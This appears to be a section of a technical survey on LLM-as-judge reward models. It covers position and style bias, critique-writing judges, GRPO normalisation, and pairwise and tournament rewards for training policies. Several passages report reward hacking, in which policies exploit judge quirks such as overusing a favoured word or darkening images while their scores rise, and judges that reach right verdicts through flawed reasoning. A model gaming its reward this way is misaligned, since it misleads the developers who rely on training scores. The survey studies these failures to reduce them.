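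Their analysis of human answers to the car dilemmas splits the answers into three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest mostly protects children and pregnant women, while the next protects doctors and executives. Disagreement on this scale does not by itself make people's pooled preferences cyclic. If more than half of a group shares one ranking and always follows it, every majority vote agrees with that ranking. A scalar model trained on such a group's answers could predict every majority vote correctly and still be wrong about what two fifths of the group want.

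## Whether a written critique steadies the verdict

In tests by Xu and colleagues, when GPT-4-Turbo had to reason before giving its verdict, its choices depended less on the order of the responses but violated transitivity about twice as often. A written critique could well have both effects. It can base the verdict on stated criteria, such as whether the arithmetic is right, rather than on surface features such as tone. But the critique is also sampled, so the verdict can change from one run to the next.

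An invented example shows the two effects side by side. A judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one that has a confident tone. If the judge overlooks the mistake, it picks the correct answer only 30% of the time, compared with 50% if the tone were neutral. For a judge that always overlooks it, the tone costs 20 points of accuracy. Now suppose the judge writes a critique first, and 80% of its critiques find the mistake. After those critiques it picks the correct answer 95% of the time, whatever the tone. Its accuracy against the confident answer is

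0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%,

and against a neutral one it is 86%, so the tone costs only 4 points. Yet two runs on the same input still disagree 30% of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18). Reading the letter probabilities, which avoids such disagreements in a judge that writes no critique, does not help here, because each critique changes them.

Always choosing the most probable token avoids disagreements between runs on the same input, but paraphrasing the input may still change an early word of the critique, and every later word depends on that word.

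### How judges learn to write critiques

A language model can write critiques when prompted, but developers usually add supervised training, reinforcement learning or both to make the critiques useful. Liu and colleagues used both for DeepSeek-GRM. For the supervised stage, they had an existing model write three critiques of each example. They discarded critiques whose scores contradicted the preference label, and dropped an example as too easy if all three critiques were right. For some examples, the prompt also identified the best response. Some of the resulting critiques relied on shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The researchers then trained the new judge to imitate the remaining critiques.

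In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge writes several critiques of the same example. Each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three critiques out of four reach the right verdict, each of the three gets +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Training makes every token of the three more likely and every token of the fourth less likely. If all four verdicts are right, the judge learns nothing from the example. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique full of mistakes gets the same reward as a sound one if both reach the right verdict.

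Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, adapted this reward to address position bias. They trained Llama models as judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. In each pair, the worse response answered a distorted version of the request or ended in a wrong mathematical result. They showed the judge every pair in both orders and, in the strictest version, rewarded it only if it was right both times. They also trained a pointwise version, which critiques one response at a time and grades it from 0 to 10, and rewarded it if the better response got the higher grade. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness, a test built from questions with checkable answers.

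| Judge | Right in both orders (%) | Flips or ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairwise, no judge training | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| J1, pairwise, ordinary reward | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1, pairwise, reward only if right in both orders | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| J1, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 |

The stricter reward reduced flipped verdicts by eight percentage points. Verdicts that were right in both orders rose by about five points, and verdicts that were wrong in both rose by about three. Accuracy in a single order stayed at 58 to 59%, so the judge became more consistent but not more accurate.

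The pointwise judge's lead comes mostly from the measure, which requires a pairwise judge to be right in both orders. If the pointwise judge's ties are settled by a coin toss, its accuracy is 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge's in a single order. The pointwise judge's advantage is that the order of the responses can't affect it. J1 has no version without a critique, so these results show how training can steady a judge that writes critiques, but not whether the critique itself helps.

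### One model with its reasoning switched on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the critique more directly. It tested the open model Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. The study ran the model as a pairwise judge with this mode on and off, using the same weights and prompt, and made six changes to pairs from RewardBench.

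| Change | Consistency without reasoning (%) | Consistency with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Note that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Note naming the author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Note giving the author's demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence about one author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse response made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

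Reasoning helped under every change, but the gain varied by subject. On mathematics and code, it raised consistency under the swap from 76.4% to 96.4% and accuracy from 77% to 96%. On ordinary chat, consistency was 95.3% with or without reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the judge used its reasoning to work out which answer was right, and so relied less on the order. The benefit may be small where there is no right answer to work out. On RewardBench's trick questions, consistency when the author was named was slightly lower with reasoning (83.7%) than without (85.7%).

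Both modes sampled their text at slightly different temperatures, and the researchers report no repeated runs on unchanged pairs, so part of the difference may be sampling noise. The model also has to be large enough. With reasoning on, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 still scored below 50% accuracy on trick questions and safety, which is worse than guessing.

### Correctness crossed with style

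*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a judge can put correctness before style. Each prompt has a correct response and a subtly wrong one, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The judge compares every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one, for nine comparisons in total. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong response is more elaborate in the three hard ones. The main score is the average of all nine.

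Each easy comparison has a matching hard one in which the two responses swap styles. The share of verdicts that style alone reverses is therefore at least as large as the drop in accuracy from easy to hard. Of the nearly 40 reward models originally tested, even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the worse response.

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) designed a judge called Branch-and-Rethink that critiques each pair of responses in two passes. In the first pass, it picks the criteria that matter most for the pair, on average 2.5 from a list of nine, and outlines possible faults. In the second, it rereads the responses with those faults in mind and gives its verdict. The table compares it with other judges, including two scalar models from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

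| Judge | Writes a critique? | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | no (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | yes | 75.2 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-DS-Distill-14B | yes | 88.9 | 81.5 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 8B | yes, two passes | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 14B | yes, two passes | 92.1 | 85.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | no (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | no (scalar) | 96.4 | 92.8 |

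The 70-billion-parameter scalar model beats the 14-billion-parameter critique-writing model by 3 points on RewardBench but trails it by 15 on RM-Bench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports an RM-Bench score of 75.4% for the scalar model, rather than 70.9%, which would narrow the gap to about 10 points. It also reports that the model scores 92.1% on easy comparisons and 54.0% on hard ones. Swapping the two responses' styles must therefore have reversed at least 38% of the model's verdicts.

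The last two rows of the table weaken the otherwise strong evidence for critiques. Skywork published the scalar models in those rows three months before *Think Twice*, which leaves them out of its comparison. The Llama version scores 97.0% on easy comparisons and 86.5% on hard ones, and an experimental version with more training data scores 97.6% and 93.5%. The minimum share of reversals falls to about 11% for the first and 4% for the second. Skywork credits its 26 million curated preference pairs for these scores. Evidently, better data can teach a scalar model to resist style without writing critiques.

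The two judges built on Qwen3-8B are the closest match in the table. The two-pass judge leads by 2.4 points on RM-Bench, and the scalar model leads by 2.7 on RewardBench. Their training data differ greatly, so neither gap can be attributed to the critique.

Some small judges that write critiques score lower than scalar models of similar size. JudgeLRM-7B averages 64.3% across the RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB tests, while four scalar models with 7 or 8 billion parameters average between 72.3% and 77.5%. Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges need to be large, but their 8-billion-parameter judge averages 82.6%, so training must matter too.

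Removing the second reasoning pass lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's score on RMB by 3.7 points, but adding a third or fourth pass also lowered accuracy, perhaps because the judge began to report faults that were not there. When the researchers stopped penalising badly formatted output, the judge learned to skip its reasoning and give only the verdict, which shows that a reward for correct verdicts does not by itself make a judge rely on its critique.

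### Correct verdicts with wrong critiques

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge's correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs in which people also explained their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each judge's critique made the same main points as the human one. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 44.2% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

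In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge model rates both as factually correct and picks the first for its structure. The human reviewer also picks the first, but does so because the second contains historical errors. If someone improved the second response's structure but left the errors in, the judge's reason for the right choice would presumably no longer hold.

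The models often gave a correct verdict with invalid reasoning because there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that guesses at random is right half the time. They almost never did this on mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely produces the right number.

The rates may be somewhat too high, because a critique can differ from the human one and still identify a real fault. The researchers checked the comparison method against their own labels on only 49 examples, and it matched the labels on 45.

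Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reward the critique as well as the verdict. A wrong verdict receives 0 and a correct one receives 1, plus a bonus if its critique matches the main points of the human critique. Few datasets include human critiques, so they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for the other examples. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the judge's writing changed and a fixed MetaRM became less accurate. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

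With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on seven tests, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained without it. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Its critiques were also more specific, using words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, whereas the judge trained on verdicts alone favoured words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Three scalar models with 8 billion parameters still scored higher on the same tests, averaging between 65.7% and 68.7%. At 32 billion parameters, the judge with the bonus reached 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

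Wang and colleagues' results weaken the case that writing a critique steadies the verdict, though they did not measure stability. If the judge would have chosen the same response whatever it wrote, its stated criteria do not steady the verdict.

### Averaging over several critiques

A developer can reduce the noise that critiques add by sampling several and averaging their scores. Suppose each critique leads to a score that equals the response's true quality plus two errors: a bias b, which is the same for every critique, and independent random noise with variance σ². The average of k scores then has an expected squared error of

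b² + σ²/k.

With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, the error is 1.25 for one critique, 0.375 for eight and 0.281 for 32, and it stays above 0.25 however many critiques the judge writes. If a judge is biased towards long answers, most of its critiques will praise the detail, and averaging them won't remove the bias.

DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from k critiques. The table shows its average accuracy on the four preference test sets from the earlier comparison of judges built on Gemma-2-27B.

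| Critiques sampled | Sum of all scores (%) | With a filter for bad critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The gains level off much as the formula predicts. If noise lowers accuracy by v points with one critique and by v/k points with k critiques, the 2.7-point gain from eight critiques implies that v is about 3.1. The predicted gain from 32 critiques is then 3.0 points, and the measured gain was 3.1. Accuracy is not squared error, so the close match may be partly luck. The match still suggests that most of the remaining mistakes come from errors the critiques share, or from disputable labels, and that sampling hundreds more critiques would hardly help.

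Less noise explains only part of the measured gain. Liu and colleagues shuffled the responses before each sample, so summing the scores also averages out position bias, and it breaks many of the ties that whole-number scores produce. A single critique, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, reached 69.9%, only 1.1 points below the summed scores of 32 sampled critiques.

The filter in the last column is a scalar model trained to recognise critiques that lead to the right verdict. Only the top-scoring half of the critiques count towards the sum. Unlike plain averaging, this can reduce a bias that the critiques share, provided the filter does not have the same bias.

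Other judges gained less. For J1, a majority vote over 32 critiques raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.2% to 61.9% at 8 billion parameters and from 72.9% to 73.7% at 70 billion. Whitehouse and colleagues also found fewer flips and ties as the number of samples grew. CLoud, which uses an added layer to turn its critique into a score, gained only 0.3 points from eight critiques, because its scores barely changed even when its critiques changed a lot. Its critiques therefore add little noise to the verdict and can do little to steady it.

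### The same model and data, with and without a critique

In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) used the same base models and preference pairs to train judges with and without critiques. The table shows the judges' accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base.

| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) | Following instructions (%) | Mathematics (%) |
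|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry, no critique | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Pairwise critique, GRPO | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Pointwise critique, GRPO | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Pointwise critique, BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

Feng and colleagues propose BTPO, in which the judge writes a critique of one response, and the response's score is the probability that the judge would then answer "Yes" when asked if it is good. If p(A) and p(B) are these probabilities averaged over possible critiques, the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). As with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, training gives more weight to pairs that the judge gets wrong. Without this weighting, the mathematics accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter judge fell from 81.6% to 62.1%.

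The two GRPO judges did much worse than the scalar model, but this is weak evidence against critiques in general. They had no supervised stage to teach them the format, and several of their scores are at or near 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Formatting errors probably account for some of that, since Feng and colleagues raised any accuracy below 50% to 50%. BTPO beat the scalar model by 1.3 to 9.1 points on all three tests with all four base models, so a critique can improve accuracy with suitable training.

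In one smaller experiment that changed only the critique, the researchers had an untrained Llama-3.2-3B write critiques, attached them to the responses, and trained a scalar model on the result. Accuracy went from 69.2% to 69.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 58.7% to 59.6% on following instructions, and from 77.2% to 78.1% on mathematics. Each test used about 800 to 1,000 pairs, so changes this small could easily be chance.

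None of these studies tested paraphrase. Feng and colleagues held the model and data fixed but measured only accuracy, while Jayarao and colleagues measured consistency but never reworded the responses. The generative judges in *reWordBench* and RMGAP wrote no critiques. Whether a critique makes a verdict more likely to survive a paraphrase is therefore still unknown. A fairly easy test would be to run a model such as Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and off on the same original and paraphrased pairs, and repeat the runs on the originals to measure the noise. If the results for swapped responses carry over to paraphrase, reasoning would help most on mathematics and code and least on ordinary chat, where a paraphrase changes the qualities that people judge.

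## From judgements to a training signal

A judge affects a policy only through the updates that its verdicts produce. Some changes in its verdicts cancel out before they reach the policy, while some tiny differences become large updates. Which of these happens depends on the training method. A common one is GRPO, which appeared above as a way to train judges. Here the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the judge supplies the rewards, and each response's advantage is

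advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage.

### What survives the formula

The table works through the formula for groups of four responses.

| Case | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ranking | 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Same scores, all 5 points lower | −3.0, −3.4, −3.8, −4.2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
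| Same scores, all ten times larger | 20, 16, 12, 8 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Equally good responses, noise of ±0.01 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.71, 0.69 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Whole-number grades, one a step higher | 8, 7, 7, 7 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Tied grades | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If rewording a prompt lowers the scores of all the responses in a group by five points, the shift cancels out and the policy gets the same update. An edit changes the update only to the extent that it moves the scores relative to each other.

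The scale of the scores cancels too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained judges with GRPO and added a bonus for correct verdicts if the judge's majority verdict was right in both orders. Within a group, either every correct verdict earned the bonus or none did. Rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the bonus had no effect.

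The fourth row is the most worrying because the responses are equally good and the judge's scores differ by only 0.02, yet the advantages are as large as if two responses were right and two were wrong. Coarse grades don't prevent this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that when one response scores one step above the rest, it gets the same advantage as one correct answer among wrong ones, however small the step. Ties are safer because they produce no update, but the policy then learns nothing from the prompt.

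A pairwise judge only compares responses, so the developer has to convert its comparisons into scores. The score is usually the win rate, the share of the other responses in the group that a response beats. In a group of three where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has a win rate of 50% and the policy gets no update. If all three also beat a fourth response, D, they each have an advantage of 0.58 and D has −1.73. A cycle therefore removes the distinctions among its members, but not those between them and the rest of the group.

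Win rates also reduce the effect of a single flipped judgement. In a group of eight with a perfect ranking, the best response wins all seven of its comparisons and has an advantage of 1.53. If the judge wrongly prefers the worst response to the best, the best response still wins six, and its advantage falls only to 1.29. If the reward came from one comparison with a fixed reference response, the same flip would turn a win into a loss.

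### When noise sets the direction

The responses in a group often say much the same thing in different words. A scalar model that is sensitive to paraphrase will give them slightly different scores for no good reason, even though it always gives the same text the same score.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true quality plus an error. If true quality varies within the group with variance V and the errors have variance τ², the share of the variation in the advantages that comes from error is

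τ² / (V + τ²).

Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Early in training, the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.2, so errors account for 20% of the variance in scores. Later, the policy writes more uniform responses and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.05. Errors then account for 80% of the variance, even though the judge and the typical size of the advantages haven't changed.

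Dividing by a group's standard deviation keeps the updates large even when there is little left to learn from the group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. One remedy is to leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. Another, which *Many Right Answers* analyses, is to divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts, so that a group with nearly equal scores has little influence.

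In one direct test with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, leaving out the division raised a policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6% and its win rate on creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1%, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. It made little difference on mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The formula predicts this, because exact rewards have no error for the division to amplify.

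### Using a judge that compares

In *RRC* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared a scalar and a generative reward model trained from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the same preference data. The generative model ranked responses much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of this advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for training a policy.

The likely reason is how the generative model's verdict was converted into a reward. The model compared each response with a single reference, the policy's own most probable response, and the reward was the probability of the letter that stood for a win. After a written critique, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1. Two good responses might both get about 0.99, and GRPO would then enlarge any tiny difference between them.

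Wang and colleagues replaced the probability with the number of wins against the other responses in the group. They ran each comparison several times, took the majority verdict, and broke cycles by discarding the verdicts with the least support. If A beats B and B beats C in all five runs, but C beats A in three of five, the procedure drops C's win over A and ranks A first. The policy scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 35.8% with the probability-based rewards. Some of the gain may come from repeating the comparisons rather than from counting wins.

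*Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, proposes training the reward model on pairwise preferences but having it score each image separately during policy training. Qwen3.5-9B changed its pairwise verdict in 54.7% of cases when the two images swapped places, so a policy trained on such verdicts could get opposite rewards for the same pair. Judging every pair in both orders would also remove the contradiction, but it would require more comparisons.

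Pairwise judging doesn't remove the problem of equally good responses either. Suppose a judge must pick a winner in each of the six comparisons among four such responses, and does so at random. The responses average 1.5 wins each, so their win rates can never all be equal, and the policy always gets an update. The most even result, in which two responses win twice and two win once, gives advantages of 1 and −1. Letting the judge declare ties reduces this problem.

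### The same policy under different rewards

The most informative comparison of reward methods is in *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to search the web and write research reports. The policy wrote eight reports per question, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged them against a rubric for that question. The judge, the data and the number of training steps stayed the same, and only the method of converting verdicts into rewards changed.

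With independent scores, the judge graded each report from 0 to 10, either overall or on each rubric item. With exhaustive pairwise judging, it compared all 28 pairs of the eight reports, and each report's reward was its win rate. In the tournaments, the judge compared the reports in four random pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the last two in a final. Each win earned a point. The researchers reshuffled the reports, repeated the tournament up to eight times, and rescaled the total points so that the best report got 1 and the worst got 0.

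The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports. The judge that supplied the rewards also did the main evaluation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model that had no part in the training, then rescored the policies from step 600.

| Reward | Step 600, training judge | Step 1,100, training judge | Step 600, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.1 | – | 14.1 |
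| Independent, overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
| Independent, score per rubric item | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| Independent, per item, with GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Pairwise win rate | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| One tournament | 42.4 | 50.2 | 38.6 |
| Two tournaments | 51.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| Three tournaments | 52.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 |
| Four tournaments | 46.3 | 55.0 | 43.1 |

Comparing reports generally worked better than scoring them one at a time, including when the other judge evaluated the results. This makes it less likely that the policies had merely learned the quirks of the training judge, although both judges are Qwen models. The pattern also held with a smaller policy and with a different training judge. On medical questions from HealthBench Professional, however, the results were close: 48.2 to 50.6 for independent scores, 51.7 for pairwise win rates and 51.1 to 52.5 for tournaments.

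The case for tournaments over plain win rates is weaker. Yang and colleagues tested ten tournament designs, including some with groups of four, and emphasise the best one. Averaged over all ten designs, policies trained with tournaments score 47.1 at step 600 and 51.8 at step 1,100, both only about one point above exhaustive pairwise judging. Each result comes from a single training run. Between the two steps, the policy trained with three tournaments lost 4.5 points and the one trained with four gained 8.7, so a gap of a few points between designs could easily be chance.

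In the GDPO row, independent scores had caught up with pairwise win rates by step 1,100. GDPO normalises the parts of the reward separately before combining them. Every method in the experiment also gave a reward of 1 for correct formatting. When one report in a group fails on format, that full point can outweigh a difference of 0.1 between two quality scores, while tournament rewards always span the full range from 0 to 1. Some of the tournaments' advantage may therefore come from giving quality more weight rather than from more reliable verdicts. With independent scores, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, did better than GRPO in only one of four comparisons, so removing the division does not generally fix weak scores.

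### ArenaRL and Pref-GRPO

Zhang, Chen and colleagues report much larger gains in *ArenaRL* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for travel planning, web research and writing. When a judge scored the same group of outputs repeatedly, its scores for a single output varied about as much as its scores for different outputs. ArenaRL instead compares pairs of outputs in both orders, ranks the outputs in a tournament, and converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards.

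| Task | Before RL | GRPO, separate scores | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate (%) | 16.4 | 16.4 | 41.8 |
| Web research, win rate on valid outputs (%) | 16.7 | 25.2 | 64.3 |
| Web research, share of valid outputs (%) | 32 | 17 | 99 |
| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

For the first two tasks, two closed models compared each output with a reference output. GRPO and ArenaRL used the same judges and rubrics in training, but GRPO's judges read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's also read the reasoning and searches that led to it. The larger gains could come from this extra information. On web research, the GRPO policy usually reached its length limit before finishing, and its 25.2% win rate is based on only 17 outputs. Writing is probably the fairest test because it involves no searches, and the gain there is 6.7 points.

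Zhang and colleagues also compared tournament designs on travel planning. A full round-robin reached an average win rate of 32.9%. A knockout reached 32.5% with half the comparisons. It first ranked the outputs against a reference so that strong ones wouldn't meet early. Comparing each output only with the reference gave 27.8%.

In image generation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that a policy's images became unnaturally dark while the reward model's scores kept rising. They attribute this to an "illusory advantage", in which GRPO turns tiny score differences into large updates. When they replaced the scores with pairwise win rates, the policy scored 69.5 on their benchmark, compared with 63.6 for the best policy trained on separate scores and 61.3 for the original model. The pairwise judge was a different model that reasons before giving a verdict, so the experiment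 changed the judge as well as the form of the reward.

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the wider spread of win rates, which Wang and colleagues list as an advantage, cannot help by itself. Win rates can help because they limit how far one extreme score stands out from the rest, and they also help if the comparisons are more accurate than the scores.

### More accurate judges and weaker policies

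Raychev and colleagues tested whether a generative judge that does better on a benchmark also trains a better policy. They studied creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes for stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new story pairs. The researchers used its verdicts to train two kinds of smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to output "A" or "B", while reasoning judges wrote a critique first and learned by GRPO.

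Each judge then supplied preferences for online DPO. In this method, the policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and training used only pairs on which its two verdicts agreed. Order-dependent verdicts therefore mostly reduced the amount of training data instead of giving the policy contradictory updates.

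At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of human stories more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the gap exceeded the sampling uncertainty.

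In one run, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a policy of the same size, and rising scores eventually stopped meaning better stories. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The reference judge's ratings imply that the step-320 policy would win about 85% of comparisons with the step-460 policy. The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions of change can be compared.

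More training could also make a judge less useful. A reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Larger judges generally helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719.

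These results do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The two kinds of judge differed in how they learned as well as in whether they wrote critiques. The reference judge was also an answer-only model from the same family, so it may miss the same flaws as the answer-only judges. When a much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two groups, it chose the answer-only group's story in 42 of 80 cases, about half. The highly rated policies were also obviously repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only group's best policy began with the same line.

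### How much improvement the data can support

A judge trained on more comparisons should have smaller errors, and a policy can then optimise against it for longer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on how far the policy moves from its starting point, K. They measure K by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Apart from constants, the gain grows as

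√min(log M, K).

If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n randomly drawn responses is on average at most σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can't lead to anything better than the best of those. Moving the policy also has a limited benefit. Picking the best of N responses corresponds to a K of about log N − 1, which is 8 for N = 8,192. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no real gain and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

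Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with scalar models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They selected the best of up to 8,192 responses and measured the real gain with the 70-billion-parameter model. The formula fitted the 0.6-billion-parameter results very well (R² = 0.992), but a fit to log M without the square root was almost as good (0.990). On either curve, the gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. A 500-fold increase in M, the full range of the experiment, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

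The trend held when the researchers added noise by reversing 33.6% of the labels. Their proof suggests why: each response is scored by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and with enough opponents the random reversals even out, so the top-scoring response is nearly as good as the best. The researchers selected among existing responses without training a policy. They also used the large model's scores to choose the stopping point, so a developer without a better judge would not know when to stop.

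### Random error and consistent bias

Random label noise averages out because it favours no particular kind of response, but a consistent bias adds up. Suppose a bias in the judge pushes the policy towards some habit by 0.1 per update, and noise adds a random push with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over T independent updates, the bias contributes 0.1 × T and the noise typically contributes about √T.

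| Updates | Push from bias | Typical push from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

On a single verdict, the bias is much smaller than the noise, but after 10,000 updates the accumulated bias is ten times as large as the accumulated noise. Random error still slows training, and it averages out only if the errors are independent. A judge that samples its verdicts draws a new error each time, but a scalar model repeats the same error whenever it scores the same text. If a phrase gets an undeserved bonus, the policy can get that bonus again by reusing the phrase.

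A perfectly stable judge can therefore be a bad target for training. In the experiments by Baldo and colleagues, the policies trained on both scalar models developed the habits described earlier, such as overusing "galactic". During 200 steps of training, the counselling policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The writing policy's score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

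This also limits the explanation in *Pref-GRPO*, because Baldo and colleagues did not divide by the group's standard deviation. Amplified noise may help a policy exploit a reward model faster, but a steady bias is enough to cause the exploitation. Once nearly every story contains the favoured word, the whole group receives the same bonus, which cancels out. Training then stops rewarding the habit but does not discourage it, because the policy hardly ever writes a story without the word.

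Baldo and colleagues countered these habits with a changing list of penalties. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's responses, looked for patterns the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for any new one. A smaller model then checked every response against the list. The final benchmark scores rose to 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing. Retraining the reward model on the patterns already found did not prevent new exploitation.

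### Does benchmark stability predict a better policy?

Few studies measure a judge's stability and then train policies with that judge, so the evidence is thin. The most direct result is still the link that *Reward Auditor* reports between risk scores and training outcomes, but that experiment trained the policies under the same kinds of edits that produced the risk scores.

The formula suggests which stability tests are most relevant to GRPO. If a typo in the prompt lowers all of a judge's scores equally, the change cancels. Sensitivity to a response's wording, length or tone affects every group, because the responses within it differ in these ways. Tests that restyle only one response are therefore more informative than tests that reword the prompt. The direction of the reversals also matters, as well as their number. If a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts and the reversals favour longer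 and shorter responses equally often, they mostly cancel over many prompts. If the same proportion of reversals all favour the longer response, the policy will learn to write longer responses.

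## What greater stability costs

A developer can make a judge more stable by adding comparisons and critiques, but this takes more computation every time the judge runs. Training the judge to ignore irrelevant changes takes extra computation only once, but it can make the judge less accurate on ordinary text.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a policy generates eight 500-token responses to a 500-token prompt. A scalar model processes the prompt with each response, for a total of 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 tokens. A pairwise judge that compares all 28 pairs in both orders, to cancel position bias, needs 56 calls. Each call contains the prompt and two responses, so the judge processes 56 × 1,500 = 84,000 tokens. The table also includes critiques of 1,000 tokens each but excludes the judge's instructions.

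| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scores | 8 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Separate scores with a critique | 8 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| All pairs, one order, letter only | 28 | 42,000 | 28 |
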